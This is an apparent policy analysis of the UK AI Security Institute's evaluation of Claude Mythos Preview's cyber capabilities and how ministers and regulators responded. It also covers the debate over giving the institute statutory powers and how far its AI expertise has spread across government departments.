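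The tests of Claude Mythos Preview are much better documented publicly. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks worldwide. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

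The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The improvement was larger on simulated attacks with many steps. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, and was the first model to finish the attack, according to The Decoder. Its performance was still improving when it reached the test's limit on computing power, so it might have done better with more.

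Two days after the results came out, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise. They quoted the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reported that they asked boards to discuss cyber risks regularly, rehearse their response to an attack and consider insurance.

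Other public bodies followed:

- Jarvis invited companies the next week to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge, and the government announced £90 million to strengthen the defences of small and medium-sized businesses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*.
- Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the risk. She referred them to the institute's evaluation and promised to check on their progress.
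- The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority began assessing the danger to finance and planned to brief leading banks, insurers and exchanges, as Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, noted in May.

The institute's evaluation went from a technical team to two ministers and at least one regulator within weeks. This is the best evidence that the institute's work changes what the rest of government does, and it does not depend on the institute's own account. Kendall also said the tests had made other countries keen to learn from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

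Ministers would probably have said something about Mythos even without the institute. Anthropic had already said publicly that the model was dangerous, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had been advising companies on their defences for years. Much of what Kendall and Jarvis recommended, such as the Cyber Essentials certificate and the NCSC's Early Warning service, already existed. The £90 million was most likely in preparation before the tests, since a government can rarely find that much money in a week. The institute added independent confirmation. Without it, ministers would have had to rely on Anthropic's description of its own product, which some people suspected was marketing.

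The letter is also a fair test of how well officials understood the evidence. The Record reported that the evaluation had significant limitations that made it hard to compare with real attacks, and that the security expert Bruce Schneier thought early claims about Mythos risked overstating the immediate threat. A short letter to company directors can't include every caveat, and the advice in this one was sensible even if Mythos proved less dangerous than it seemed.

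An estimate of how fast AI was improving caused more trouble. In December 2025 the government had said that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling roughly every eight months. By April, Computer Weekly was reporting the institute's new estimate as frontier models' "capabilities" doubling every four months. That is an eightfold increase in a year, compared with less than threefold at the old rate. But an eightfold increase in the length of tasks does not make a model eight times as dangerous. An official who missed this could plan for the wrong threat, though the new estimate was a good reason to hurry either way.

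### Whether advice is enough without legal powers

The Mythos tests were possible because Anthropic chose to allow them. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to the institute first. The institute therefore couldn't test the model before its release, so officials had no pre-release results from the institute to interpret, however much technical knowledge they had gained.

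The government defended the voluntary system. In August, before the Mythos 5.1 release, Narayan had called Britain's early access to frontier models "really, really unique", since only the United States shared it. He was willing to consider regulation if it would help but did not want to obsess over the mechanism, according to ITPro's *Reports*. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about Anthropic's decision in Parliament on 9 September, Burnham accepted that AI posed risks to national security. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the week before, as LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported. An opinion piece in Mint that month argued that Britain already had the kind of watchdog American technology leaders were asking for.

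Others thought the incident had shown the limits of relying on goodwill. That same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused" and wanted the institute to have a basis in statute. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*, OpenAI also favoured AI-specific rules in Britain, with a central role for the institute. A month later, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder.

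The most detailed proposal came from MPs on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute but identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a legal power to see a model and of a duty on companies to report incidents. The committee wanted ministers to decide which risks were acceptable, the institute to supply the evidence and a separate regulator to enforce the rules. The regulator could pause dangerous training or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. An earlier opinion piece, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), suggested making the institute itself the regulator.

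Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, calling it a critical step towards "the power and independence" the institute needed. Two years later the institute still had no statutory footing and no right to demand a model. On 30 November Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluation.

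The dispute is partly about whether a British law would work on an American company. The committee acknowledged that most of the advanced models come from firms based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's reach. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but the company might respond by releasing it there late or not at all. If the White House had asked the company to hold a model back, as the press reported in September, a British law would leave the company facing conflicting demands from two governments. But Britain is a valuable market, and a legal duty would give a company that wanted to cooperate a good reason to do so.

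A law would also affect recruitment. A separate regulator would need technical staff and might try to hire them from the institute. Turning the institute into the regulator would avoid that competition, but its researchers would spend more time on enforcement, and companies might tell them less. The committee's division of labour seems more likely to keep the institute attractive to researchers, provided the regulator can use the institute's evidence without copying its whole team. Testing depends on access, so the case for some legal power is strong, though that power would not guarantee early access to every model.

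### How far the expertise has spread

By late 2026 the institute's knowledge had reached the centre of government. Its directors' letter of 29 November helped persuade Burnham to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, and he announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street.

The letter was one cause among others. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated, and a cyber attack had taken services at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offline the previous week. According to The Straits Times, he said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quoted the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office. This is a little unfair, because the Prime Minister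 brought the AI minister into Cabinet meetings and set up the AI Taskforce in his first week. But although he had inherited Leung as his adviser and a well-funded institute, he still seems to have needed an attack on a large department before he took personal charge of the risks.

The same article quoted a Politico journalist who described Narayan as the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander". The joke was about ministers and doesn't show what officials know, but it points to a real weakness, because the government loses ministers' knowledge when they leave. Kendall, who had acted quickly on the Mythos results in April, lost her job in July.

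Other departments did not obviously apply the lesson of Mythos to themselves. In April the government told every business to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Burnham asked for a rapid review of all departments' cyber defences more than seven months later, after the DWP attack. The government also planned to review whether its new cyber security law should cover its own services, so the bill did not yet cover them. Departments may have improved their defences over the summer without announcing it, and the cause of the DWP attack was still under investigation. But the delay suggests that a warning from the institute does not automatically change what a large department does.

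The technical allowance that brought researchers into Whitehall may also discourage them from moving between departments. An engineer at Level 5 who moved to an ordinary Grade 7 post in another department would probably lose at least £40,000 a year. If she had joined on a two-year exceptional appointment, she would probably also have to compete for the new job. Most of the people known to have moved between the institute and other parts of government, such as Ilott and Beaumont, were managers, whose pay does not depend on the allowance.

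The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that the government could not manage AI safety without the right skills. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credited the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, which no other department seems able to do. It would be wasteful for each department to try. A transport official needs to know when to call the institute and what to do with its answer, but not how to break a model's safeguards.

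By that standard, expertise has spread to No 10, the security agencies and some regulators, mostly in cyber security. There is little public evidence of it in the departments that run schools, hospitals and benefits. The AI Taskforce wants these departments to adopt AI, so their officials will soon have to judge AI systems whether or not anyone from the institute can help.
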